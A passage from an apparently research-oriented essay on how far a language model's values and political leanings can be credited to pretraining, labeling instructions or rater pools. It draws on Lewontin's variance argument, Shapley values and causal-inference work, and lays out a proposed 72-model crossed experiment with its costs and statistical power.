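This result and the findings of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) can both be true, even though that paper attributes the partisan leaning mainly to the later training. It placed the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 near the American political center and their instruction-tuned versions near strong Democrats. The findings are compatible because a correlation does not measure the overall strength of the stances. If a corpus has stances of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4 on three issues and a base model has 0.08, 0.04 and −0.04, the correlation is perfect even though the model is almost neutral. Later training could then strengthen a pattern already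 present in the base model.

Ceron and colleagues found that 3.8% of sampled documents in OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset lean left and 2.2% lean right. Researchers could balance the two by removing about 1.7% of the documents, a change not much larger than the 1% that Tice and colleagues added. They could then train one model on the original dataset and another on the balanced one, fine-tune both identically, and compare them to test whether the imbalance affects a model's politics.

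### Cost and ordinary web text

Such an experiment is expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, training five models on each of four corpora would cost about $800,000, and the results would still apply only to small models. The group behind the study says in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that it is moving away from full pretraining runs. Adding documents to an existing base model is far cheaper, but it again tests only the last text a model sees.

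Small models also limit what researchers can measure. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions because their models could not carry out long tasks with tools, and OpenAI found no consistent effect on such tasks in a more capable model. Results also don't necessarily hold for smaller models. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount they tried.

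The synthetic documents are also unlike most of the web, where few subjects get thousands of articles that all make the same point. They show that pretraining text can change a model's choices, but not how much ordinary text does. The filtered corpus is more informative about ordinary text. Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points before post-training and by 4.1 to 9.6 points afterward, depending on the prompt. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favorable writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that gloomy portrayals were responsible for the higher rate.

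Some kinds of real text do make up a large share of the data, however, especially in languages with little text on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a far larger share than the synthetic documents had in Tice and colleagues' corpora. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that models are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, the paper also includes an experiment that gave an open model additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. The experiment tests the effect of real propaganda, but the model was trained on it last, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

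## Why the effects of the three sources do not add up

A model's values can be divided into shares from pretraining, labeling instructions and rater pools only if each source has the same effect whatever the other two are. There is reason to doubt this. For example, DPO on the same preference pairs moved models by very different amounts depending on the stances they started with.

### Interactions

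Keep the rater pool fixed and consider two base models and two sets of instructions. The interaction between base model and instructions is

[v(b1, g1, r) − v(b1, g2, r)] − [v(b2, g1, r) − v(b2, g2, r)].

Each bracket is the effect of the instructions with one base model. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero, and changing both the base and the instructions changes v by the sum of the separate effects. In the earlier example, the instructions changed v by 25 points with one base and by 5 with another, so the interaction is 20 points. Regrouping the four terms gives the difference between two effects of the base model. The same 20 points therefore also measure how much the effect of the base depends on the instructions, and they can't be attributed to either source alone.

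Any two of the three sources can interact, and so can all three together. For instance, detailed guidelines might narrow the gap between two rater pools with one base model but not with another.

Interactions arise easily. Suppose v is the probability that a model supports some policy, and v is 0.50 for one base model and 0.90 for another. Training on a reward then adds 1 to the log-odds of support, ln[v / (1 − v)], in both.

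| | Without the reward | With the reward | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Second base | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.061 |
| Effect of the base | 0.400 | 0.230 | |

The reward multiplies the odds of support by 2.72 in both rows. But the second base's rate of support starts near its limit, so the same reward changes that rate only about a quarter as much. The interaction is 0.170 in size.

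### Credit depends on the order

Support rises from 0.500 for the first base without the reward to 0.961 for the second base with it, a difference of 0.461. The same four support values divide this difference in two ways, depending on which source we change first. If we change the reward first and then the base, the steps are 0.231 and 0.230, and the two sources seem equally important. If we change the base first, the steps are 0.400 and 0.061, and the base gets 87% of the credit.

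Subtracting one checkpoint from the next follows the order of training, in which pretraining comes first. That order does not settle how to divide the difference between two finished models among the three sources, because neither model was ever turned into the other.

Another convention measures each source by what would be missing without it. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the final model's behavior minus the behavior it would have shown if that stage's updates had not happened and the others had. In the example, undoing the change of base lowers support by 0.230 and undoing the reward lowers it by 0.061. These add up to 0.291, which is 0.170 less than the total change. That difference is the interaction, which this convention assigns to neither source.

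To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of every update step with a first-order approximation and add up the steps in each stage. Their estimates for different stages therefore add up by construction, even when the true effects don't. The approximation is also most accurate for small changes. At a probability of 0.961, the slope of the curve relating probability to log-odds is 0.038, so a first-order estimate of the effect would be 0.038 instead of 0.061 for the reward, and 0.083 instead of 0.230 for the base. The method may still be good enough to find the stage that introduced a fault, as Zhang and colleagues do with image classifiers and toxicity detectors. It is less suited to dividing an effect between stages as large as pretraining and preference training.

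A method from game theory, the Shapley value, treats the sources evenly by averaging over every order. With two sources there are two orders:

- reward: (0.231 + 0.061) / 2 = 0.146
- base: (0.400 + 0.230) / 2 = 0.315

These shares add up to the full 0.461. With three sources, there are six orders in which to change them, and the calculation needs v for all eight combinations of the two versions of each source. The effect of changing a source gets a weight of one third when that source changes first, one third when it changes last, and one sixth in each of the two cases where one other source has already changed.

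Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order and gives equal credit to two sources that play the same part. But the average may not match the change in any actual model. In the example, the reward changes the model with the first base by 0.231 and the model with the second by 0.061, so neither changes by the average of 0.146. The average splits the interaction equally between the sources because that seems fair, and nothing that happened in training determines the split.

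The shares also depend on which models we compare. If the second base supported the policy with probability 0.60 instead of 0.90, the same reward would raise that to 0.803. The Shapley shares would be 0.217 for the reward and 0.086 for the base, so the reward would now look far more important.

### A scale on which base and reward do add

The interaction in the example disappears if we measure log-odds instead of probabilities. This follows from the earlier formula for the ideal tuned model, π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z, with R for the reward. Take any two answers, y and y′. Dividing one tuned probability by the other cancels the constant Z, and taking logarithms gives

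ln[π\*(y) / π\*(y′)] = ln[π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] + [R(y) − R(y′)] / β.

The first term on the right depends on the base model and the second on the reward. In the example, the base models differ by 2.20 on this scale both before and after training, and the reward adds 1 to each, so the order of the changes no longer matters.

So whether two sources interact can depend on the unit of measurement. Log-odds aren't the right unit for every purpose. People who use a chatbot see its answers, and raising the probability of support from 0.90 to 0.961 changes about six answers in a hundred, however large the change in log-odds.

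Most tests also average over many questions, which can make the interaction reappear even in log-odds. Suppose one base model supports each of 200 policies with probability 0.5, while another supports half of them with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.9. Both average 0.5. If a reward adds 1 to the log-odds on every question, the first model's average rises to 0.731 and the second's to only 0.596. In log-odds, these averages have risen by 1 and 0.39. A researcher who saw only the averages would find an interaction between base model and reward, even though their effects add in log-odds on each question.

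### When the reward is not fixed

The equation holds the reward fixed, but the base can influence the reward too. Suppose a developer builds both the chat model and the reward model on the same base, with β = 1. On some question, switching to another base raises the chat model's starting log-odds by 2.2 and raises the reward difference learned from the same labels from 1 to 1.5. The switch therefore adds 2.7 in total, 0.5 of it through the reward. A breakdown by training stage would count this 0.5 as an effect of preference training, while an experiment that swapped both bases would count it as an effect of the base. Christian and colleagues therefore argue that correcting the penalty that ties a chat model to its base addresses only half the problem.

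The effects of the base model and the labels add up only if the labels have the same effect whatever bias the reward model inherits from its base. In Christian and colleagues' training runs, the same preferences moved the Gemma and Llama reward models in opposite directions, so the labels' effect depended on the base model.

Instructions and raters can interact in a similar way, before any model is trained. Suppose raters give their own opinions, and 70% of one pool but only 40% of another prefer answer A to answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score differences are 0.85 and −0.41, so switching pools changes the reward difference by 1.25. If detailed guidelines leave the first pool at 70% but bring the second to 65%, switching pools changes it by only 0.23. With β = 1, the chat model's log-odds change by the same amounts. If the guidelines closed the gap completely, no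 change of scale could restore additivity, because the pools would be equal with the guidelines and still differ without them.

The studies that crossed guidelines with rater groups give only suggestive evidence that the guidelines changed the gaps between the groups, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Lewontin's argument about shares of variance

Geneticists had this argument decades ago. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ is highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for most of its variance. Some people concluded that spending more on education would do little to change IQ scores. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1974 with *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006).

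Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so it makes no sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from each. Scientists therefore ask a different question, which is how much of the variation between people comes from differences in their genes and how much from differences in their environments. The standard method, analysis of variance, writes each person's deviation from the average as a sum:

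deviation = genetic part + environmental part + interaction + chance.

The genetic part is how far the average for people with the same genes lies from the overall average, and the environmental part is the same difference for people with the same environment. Lewontin's main objection is that these averages depend on which genes and environments are common in the population. The resulting shares are "local", because a different mix would change them even if genes and environments worked as before.

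The same thing happens with language models. The table applies the method to the example above, with half the models trained on the reward in each collection.

| Models in the collection | Share of variance from the base | From the reward | From the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases at 0.50 and 0.90, equally common | 78% | 17% | 6% |
| The same bases, with nine models in ten using the first | 42% | 54% | 3% |
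| Bases at 0.50 and 0.60, equally common | 14% | 86% | less than 1% |

The base's share falls from 78% to 42% merely because the first base became more popular. No model behaves any differently.

Lewontin warns against concluding that causes add up when the data show little interaction, because a narrow range of conditions usually hides interactions that would appear over a wider one. In the last row, the bases are similar and the interaction nearly vanishes, although the same rule connects base, reward and behavior in all three rows.

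The shares also do not predict what would happen if one source stopped varying. In the first collection, support has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If every developer stopped using the reward, the standard deviation would rise to 20 points even though one source of variation had gone, because the reward had been raising support more in the less supportive base than in the other. If every developer adopted the reward, the standard deviation would fall to 11 points.

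The share of variance a source explains is a poor guide to what changing that source could achieve. A trait can be 100% heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment is altered in a simple way, as treatments for inherited metabolic diseases show. Likewise, if every developer used the same labeling instructions, the instructions would explain none of the variance between models, but new instructions might still change every model.

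Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction" instead, a table or graph of what each genotype produces in each environment. One of his graphs plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different versions of a chromosome at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Many of the lines cross, so the version that survived best at one temperature was not the best at another. Each cause's share of the variation applies beyond the population sampled only if the lines are parallel, which means that the effects of genotype and environment add up.

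For a language model, the norm of reaction is v(b, g, r) with the base b fixed and the instructions g and raters r varying. Lewontin notes that nobody can measure this norm for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise the same genotype in many environments. A base model is much easier to study because researchers can copy it and train each copy differently.

### Why additivity is not enough for a ranking

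Even parallel lines don't show which cause matters more. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, with the same background in both cases. The effects defined with v(b, g, r) have this form.

Northcott's invented example has three breeds of plant and three fertilizers, with no interaction between breed and fertilizer. Analysis of variance attributes about 97% of the variation in height to the fertilizer. A farmer who grows the breeds in equal numbers and uses the fertilizers equally might be able to raise the average height by 3 units by using more of the expensive fertilizer, or by 5 units by switching entirely to the best breed. Switching breed would be the better investment, even though breed accounts for a tiny share of the variance. If the farmer could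 instead afford a larger change in fertilizer that added 7.5 units, but only a partial switch of breed that added 2.5, changing the fertilizer would be better.

For a developer, changing the base model may affect a model's values more than rewriting one sentence of the labeling guidelines, but less than replacing the whole document.

### The reply that local effects are still effects

The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended heritability research against Lewontin, mainly by arguing that a local analysis can still be causal (Oftedal, *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, 2005). If a difference in one factor makes a difference to another in a particular setting, the first is a cause there, whatever happens elsewhere. Egeland's *Heritability and Etiology* (2023) adds that demanding more than this would rule out much of medicine and psychology. For example, we know that eating sugar can cause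 diabetes without having studied it under every possible condition.

When researchers train one base model on two sets of randomly assigned labels, the resulting difference is a real effect of the labels on that base, even if the labels affect another base differently. Such local effects can be more useful than general ones. If new guidelines make one base 10 points more neutral and another 10 points less neutral, the average effect is zero, but a developer who uses only the first base needs to know about the 10-point increase.

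It is harder to tell how far a local result extends. Sesardic expects similar results in similar populations, and Egeland thinks generalization should be tested rather than ruled out in advance. Oftedal accepts that local effects are causal but doubts that researchers can tell when complex environments are similar enough, because seemingly small differences may have large effects. There is some reason for the same caution with language models, since replacing just 2% of the fine-tuning examples undid most of the charter documents' effect on one model's behavior.

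Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, distinguishes between stable and invariant causal relationships. A relationship is stable if it holds when background conditions change, and invariant if it holds over a wide range of values of the cause itself. A relationship that lacks both properties is still causal, but it explains less. For example, an effect of detailed guidelines is stable if it appears with many base models and rater pools, and invariant if the same pattern continues as the guidelines grow from one page to 300. Researchers can test both properties without dividing a model's values into percentages among the three sources.

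The reply is a weaker defense of the percentages themselves. A share of variance describes a particular collection, so the researcher has to choose one. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses whether to use an even mix of genotypes and environments, a mix that suits the researcher's interests or the mix that history produced. For chatbots, a researcher could weight every base model equally or by its number of users. Both choices are reasonable, and they could produce quite different shares.

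### "Most of a model's values come from pretraining"

Whether this claim is true depends on what pretraining is compared with. If the comparison is with no pretraining at all, the claim is true but uninformative, because an untrained network has no stances to express. Northcott makes the same point about plants. A plant could not exist without genes or without an environment, so on this comparison each is responsible for the plant's whole height.

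Comparing models' bias patterns can point to a different stage than measuring which stage changed a model's score. Itzhak and colleagues conclude from their comparison of bias patterns that cognitive biases are shaped mainly by pretraining, yet the pretrained models often showed little bias. One of their measures was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, so almost all of the bias on this measure appeared during fine-tuning.

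These findings can both be correct. A base model may show almost no bias and still influence which biases fine-tuning brings out. Itzhak and colleagues call this influence a latent bias. It is an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning, so crediting it to pretraining alone would be misleading. Their experiment has all four combinations of base model and instruction data, so they could calculate the interaction for each of the 32 biases. Grouping the models by similarity doesn't measure the interaction, because models can cluster by base even when the same instruction data affects each base differently.

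The result also depends on which two base models and two datasets are compared. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly because their fine-tuned versions had shown opposite trends on some biases. Two base models from the same developer might differ less, and the instruction data would then account for a larger share of the variation in bias.

The same caution applies to the finding that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in token rankings among ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. If the sample had contained only Llama models, the choice of base would have explained none of the variation, and adding models built on Qwen would probably change the figure.

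Christian and colleagues also point out that pretraining data exceeds preference data by many orders of magnitude, and argue that this creates biases that preference training can't easily override. But the amount of data used in each stage doesn't measure how much that stage contributes to a model's values, just as the volumes of brick and mortar don't measure how much each contributes to a wall.

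A narrower claim is easier to defend and use. For example, a developer choosing between Llama and Gemma as the base for a reward model can consult the measured difference between reward models built on each and trained on the same preferences. If the choice is whether to pay for a new base model or new labeling guidelines, the developer needs to know what each would change in their current model.

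## What each design can attribute, and what a full experiment would need

The experiments described so far answer different parts of the causal question of whether new guidelines or a new base model would change a developer's chatbot. In the table, "the particular people" means that each condition had only one sample of raters, whose personal habits could explain some of the difference between conditions.

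| Design | What varied | What stayed fixed | What researchers assigned at random | Strongest causal claim | Main remaining confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing finished chatbots | Base, instructions and raters together | The test | Nothing | None about a single source | All other differences between developers |
| PRISM groups | Raters and their conversations | Base and training method | Neither raters nor prompts | This group's data changed the model | Topics and answers |
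| Three pools rating the same comments | Rater pool | Comments, questions, base | Nothing | These pools' labels changed a classifier | The particular people |
| US and German raters | Rater group | Definitions, bases, number of ratings | Items to raters | These people's ratings changed seven chat models | The particular people |
| One pool, different instructions | Instructions | Items, pool, base | Raters to instructions | The instructions changed this pool's labels | For the classifiers, the particular people |
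| BeaverTails rankings | Helpfulness or harmlessness | Answers, workers, base | Nothing | The criterion changed a chat model | Visible safety labels |
| Guidelines crossed with political groups | Guidelines and rater group | Sentences, base | Raters to guidelines | The guidelines changed labels within a group | The particular people |
| Same preferences, different bases | Starting model | Preference data, settings | Nothing | The starting model changed the reward model | Earlier instruction tuning |
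| Successive checkpoints | Training stage | Earlier training | Nothing | Adding the stage changed the score | Everything else in the stage |
| Altered pretraining text | Part of the text | Later training | Nothing | The text changed the model's choices | Chance differences between single runs |

"Nothing" in the fourth column is not always a weakness. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines a treatment's effect on a person or object as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome with a stated alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers can instead assign many people at random and compare the averages, or use two objects alike enough for one to stand in for the other. People are never that alike, so experiments on labeling instructions need random assignment. Copies of a checkpoint are identical, so if researchers train one copy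 on each of two sets of labels, only the labels and the randomness of training can make the results differ.

### Why a pool effect is not the effect of a trait

Researchers can train a model on either pool's labels, so the choice of pool is a treatment and can have a causal effect on the model. They can't assign ethnicity or politics to a rater. Holland argues that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. He gives the example of a student who did well on an exam. If the explanation is that her teacher coached her, we can ask how she would have done without the coaching. We can't run an equivalent experiment on her if the explanation is that she is a woman, so in Holland's view that explanation can mean only that women did better than men.

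Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on the Black participants' ratings from Ali and colleagues and another on the White participants' ratings. If the models differ by more than random variation in training would explain, the choice of ratings caused the difference. To attribute the difference to ethnicity, the developer would need to know how the same people would have rated the answers if their ethnicity had been different, and it is unclear what else about their lives would then have changed.

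Adjusting for income or education doesn't solve this problem. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) point out that nearly everything researchers measure about a person comes after race. If discrimination lowers some raters' incomes, comparing only people with equal incomes removes part of what many people would call an effect of race. Racial categories also differ between countries, so a pool of "Black raters" in the United States and one in Brazil may not be the same treatment.

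The paper behind the slides, Sen and Wasow (2016), *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, proposes dividing race into elements, some of which researchers can change. It recommends two kinds of study:

- **Varying a racial cue.** Researchers could attach the surname Washington or Krueger to the same post. According to the slides, about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 97% of people named Krueger are White. This would show how raters respond to a writer's apparent race, but not how the raters' own race matters.
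- **Varying one element within a group.** For the DICES reply about "the lynching tree", researchers could give a random half of the White raters a short history of lynching. If those raters then judged the reply more as the Black raters did, historical knowledge would probably explain part of the gap.

Holland accepts schooling as a possible cause, because a student could have gone to a different school, but finds voluntary acts such as studying for an exam harder to classify. Political views are similarly hard to classify, since people can change them but an experimenter can't simply assign them.

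Traits are still useful in causal research. Holland (2003) argues in *Causation and Race* that race can help explain how the effects of other treatments differ between groups. Similarly, if researchers randomly assign guidelines among liberal raters and among conservative raters, they can estimate the guidelines' effect on each group. A developer can use that result without knowing why the groups respond differently. Researchers who want to know why can follow Woodward (2026), who recommends in *Race as a Cause* that they study specific mechanisms instead of treating race itself as the cause.

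### A design with 12 datasets and 72 models

A full experiment would cross two base models, two sets of instructions and two rater pools. The instructions might ask for the rater's own preference or for a judgment under a written standard. The pools might be liberals and conservatives, or the workers of two labeling companies. One version would work like this:

1. Collect 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, and use these pairs throughout.
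2. Recruit 600 people from each pool and divide them at random into six groups of 100. Give three groups each set of instructions. Each person judges 50 pairs, so every group labels all 5,000 once. Each combination of instructions and pool now has three independent draws of raters, which makes 12 labeled datasets.
3. Start from two pretrained models and fine-tune both on the same demonstrations, using three random seeds for each.
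4. Train a copy of each of the six resulting models on each dataset with DPO. This produces 12 × 2 × 3, or 72, models.

If a judgment takes two minutes and raters earn $15 an hour, the 60,000 judgments would cost about $30,000 in wages.

Starting from pretrained models keeps earlier instruction tuning out of the comparison, which the experiment by Christian and colleagues did not do. To isolate the effect of the pretraining text, researchers would need two models that differ only in the text they were pretrained on.

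The same labels can train both bases only because the candidate answers are fixed. If each base wrote its own answers, raters would have to judge two sets, and the experiment would need 24 datasets instead of 12. A difference between the trained models could then also come from the answers the raters saw, not just from the bases. Ali and colleagues avoided this by having one model write every answer and using the ratings to train seven others.

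If the fixed answers are much worse than what the trained models would write, though, even the preferred ones can teach bad habits, as apparently happened when researchers trained Olmo on old harmlessness data. Including answers from both fine-tuned bases and from other models would reduce this risk. The design would still leave out one effect of the base model, which in ordinary development often writes the answers that raters compare.

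### Counting draws of raters, not ratings

The 60,000 judgments come from only 1,200 people in 12 groups. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the rule that "sample size is where you randomise". Weighing one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten measurements but only one animal of each sex. Treating such repeated measurements as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% of a random sample of 200 animal studies, and correct replication in only 22%.

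Ratings have the same structure, because one strict person can affect 50 labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. They compared a simulated model that answered like the raters in DICES-350 with one that had 30% of its answers changed at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together. In another dataset, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

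When the outcome is a trained model, the unit for comparing pools or instructions is the group, not the individual rater, because all 100 people in a group help train the same models. Researchers could instead combine the three groups in each condition and train on all 300 people's labels. That might produce better models, but researchers couldn't then tell how much the models depend on who happened to take part.

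Suppose models trained on different draws from the same pool vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and repeated training on the same labels adds variation of 2 points. Each pool has six draws and 36 models, so the estimated difference between pools has a standard error of

√[2(4²/6 + 2²/36)] ≈ 2.4 points.

Treating all 72 models as independent would give an error of about 1.1 points, less than half the correct figure. Using ten times as many seeds would reduce the error only to 2.3. Using six draws of raters per condition, with one seed each, would reduce it to 1.7 with just 48 models, though labeling would cost twice as much. Researchers should therefore usually spend extra money on raters before seeds.

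With 12 datasets, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a pool effect of about 7.5 points. The interaction between instructions and pools has twice the standard error, so it would have to be about 15 points to have the same chance of being detected. Larger groups of raters would reduce both figures. Interactions with the base model are easier to detect, because both base models train on every dataset and an unusually strict group of raters affects both.

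Drawing more samples from the same source doesn't widen the population that the results describe. Lazic and colleagues explain that comparing one strain of outbred mice with one strain of inbred mice can't show that outbred mice are smarter in general, however many mice are tested. Likewise, an experiment with two base models supports conclusions only about those two models. If conservative raters are all recruited through one website, the results apply only to conservatives who use that website, and a broader claim would require recruiting in several places.

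The number of test questions also matters. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same items, adding participants increases the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit set by the items. If the gap between two pools' models varies from question to question by 15 points, the test's error is about 2.1 points with 50 questions and about 0.5 with 1,000, however many raters and models the experiment includes.

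### Running half of the combinations

It may be tempting to save money by running only four of the eight combinations. Suppose the base model has no effect at all, and a model's support for some policy depends only on the instructions and the pool:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 60% | 40% |
| Written standard | 50% | 50% |

Researchers running a balanced half of the experiment might train base A on labels that pool 1 gave from its own preferences and labels that pool 2 gave under the written standard. They would train base B on the other two sets. Base A's models would then average 55% and base B's 45%, which would look like a 10-point effect of the base. This apparent effect comes entirely from the interaction between instructions and pools, so base B would have appeared 10 points higher if the researchers had chosen the other half.

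NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, shows that running only half the combinations in a design with three two-level factors mixes each factor's main effect with the interaction of the other two. For example, the estimated effect of the base model would include the interaction between the labeling instructions and the rater pool.

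Engineers often accept this because they expect interactions to be small, but here the size of the interactions is one of the main things researchers want to learn. The half-sized design also reduces only the number of training runs, by half. Its four runs still use all four combinations of instructions and pool, so researchers would need all 12 labeled datasets. If money is short, using one base model would also halve the training, and would still give unconfounded estimates of the other two effects and their interaction for that base model.

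### Choosing tests and judges

A well-designed training experiment can still fail if its test measures values poorly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 international survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

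Allowing a neutral answer can matter even more. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose whether to favor lives in one country over another, it seemed to value some nationalities more. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. A researcher who used only one version of the question could therefore conclude either that the model favors some nationalities or that it doesn't, depending on the version. The neutral answers don't prove that the model had no preferences, because a model trained to avoid taking sides might also choose them.

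A controlled comparison removes some of this instability. If reversing the options raises every model's score by 10 points, the difference between two models stays the same. That difference changes only if the format affects models trained on one pool's labels more than those trained on the other's. Researchers should therefore test all 72 models with several formats and report the effects separately for each format.

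A full experiment would also need to measure more than one outcome. Khan and colleagues sorted countries into groups by their scores on six cultural dimensions, using both human and model answers. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full groupings little better than chance. Desirable and undesirable qualities can occur together. In Ali and colleagues' study, 20.8% of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

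Reasonable outcomes to measure would include stances on policies, choices between competing values, free-form answers to ordinary requests, and, separately, refusals. But with ten independent outcomes and a 5% significance threshold, at least one has about a 40% chance of looking significant when nothing has changed. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the analysis in advance. Researchers could name one main outcome before training starts and test any surprising results on the others in a second experiment.

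Free-form answers need a judge, and if the judge is a model, its own values can affect the scores. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with human raters of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models weren't told whom to represent, their judgments were generally closest to those of White, college-educated people. Such a judge could favor models trained on White raters' preferences.

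As with Ali and colleagues' models, the best check is to have new raters from both pools judge answers from both sets of models, without knowing which set each answer came from. If both pools prefer the same models, those models are probably better by a standard that the pools share.

Human evaluation also requires many people. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that one common measure needed at least 25 raters per item to distinguish two models, even with 1,000 items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that, with the number of documents and judgments held fixed, the chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when a few people gave all the judgments.

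### Replacing the raters with simulated ones

Recruiting 1,200 people is the slowest part of the experiment, so researchers may want to give a language model demographic profiles and collect its judgments instead. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested this, by telling models to judge each text as, for example, a Black woman would. For instruction-tuned models, the profiles barely changed overall agreement with the corresponding human groups. But agreement rose slightly for White raters and fell for Black raters, with the largest drop on offensiveness.

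A comparison of rater pools depends more on the gap between two simulated groups than on either group's agreement with people, because an error common to both groups cancels out. The table shows these gaps, calculated from the paper's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the gap between the human groups, then the gap between the simulated groups.

| Task | Black minus White | Asian minus White | Women minus men |
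|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070, +0.106 | +0.015, +0.036 | −0.003, +0.043 |
| Politeness | +0.029, −0.048 | −0.026, −0.022 | −0.004, −0.011 |
| Intimacy | +0.043, +0.047 | −0.030, +0.018 | +0.029, +0.014 |

Some simulated gaps are close to the human ones, but others are too large or have the wrong sign. On offensiveness, the models produced a gender gap that the human ratings don't show, although the human figures are uncertain because only 251 people rated offensiveness. A researcher who had only the simulated ratings could not tell which gaps to trust. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help, because the effect of the profiles was unrelated to size among models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

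More detailed demographic profiles don't reliably improve a model's agreement with people either. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested five open models with every combination of the available traits. On toxicity, Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. No model did best with all eight traits. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

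Short profiles may have scored better partly by luck, because the best pair was picked from 28 possible pairs of the eight traits, while there is only one profile with all eight. Still, real raters have all their traits at once, so a method that often gets worse as the description becomes more complete is a poor substitute for them.

Simulated raters also change what the experiment measures. Telling a model to answer as a conservative gives the same rater a new instruction, so it varies g, not r. A thousand simulated conservatives all share one model's training, and rerunning them with another random seed does not sample new people. They can still be useful in a pilot, for example to find confusing wording in a form before anyone pays for labels. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting should not replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.
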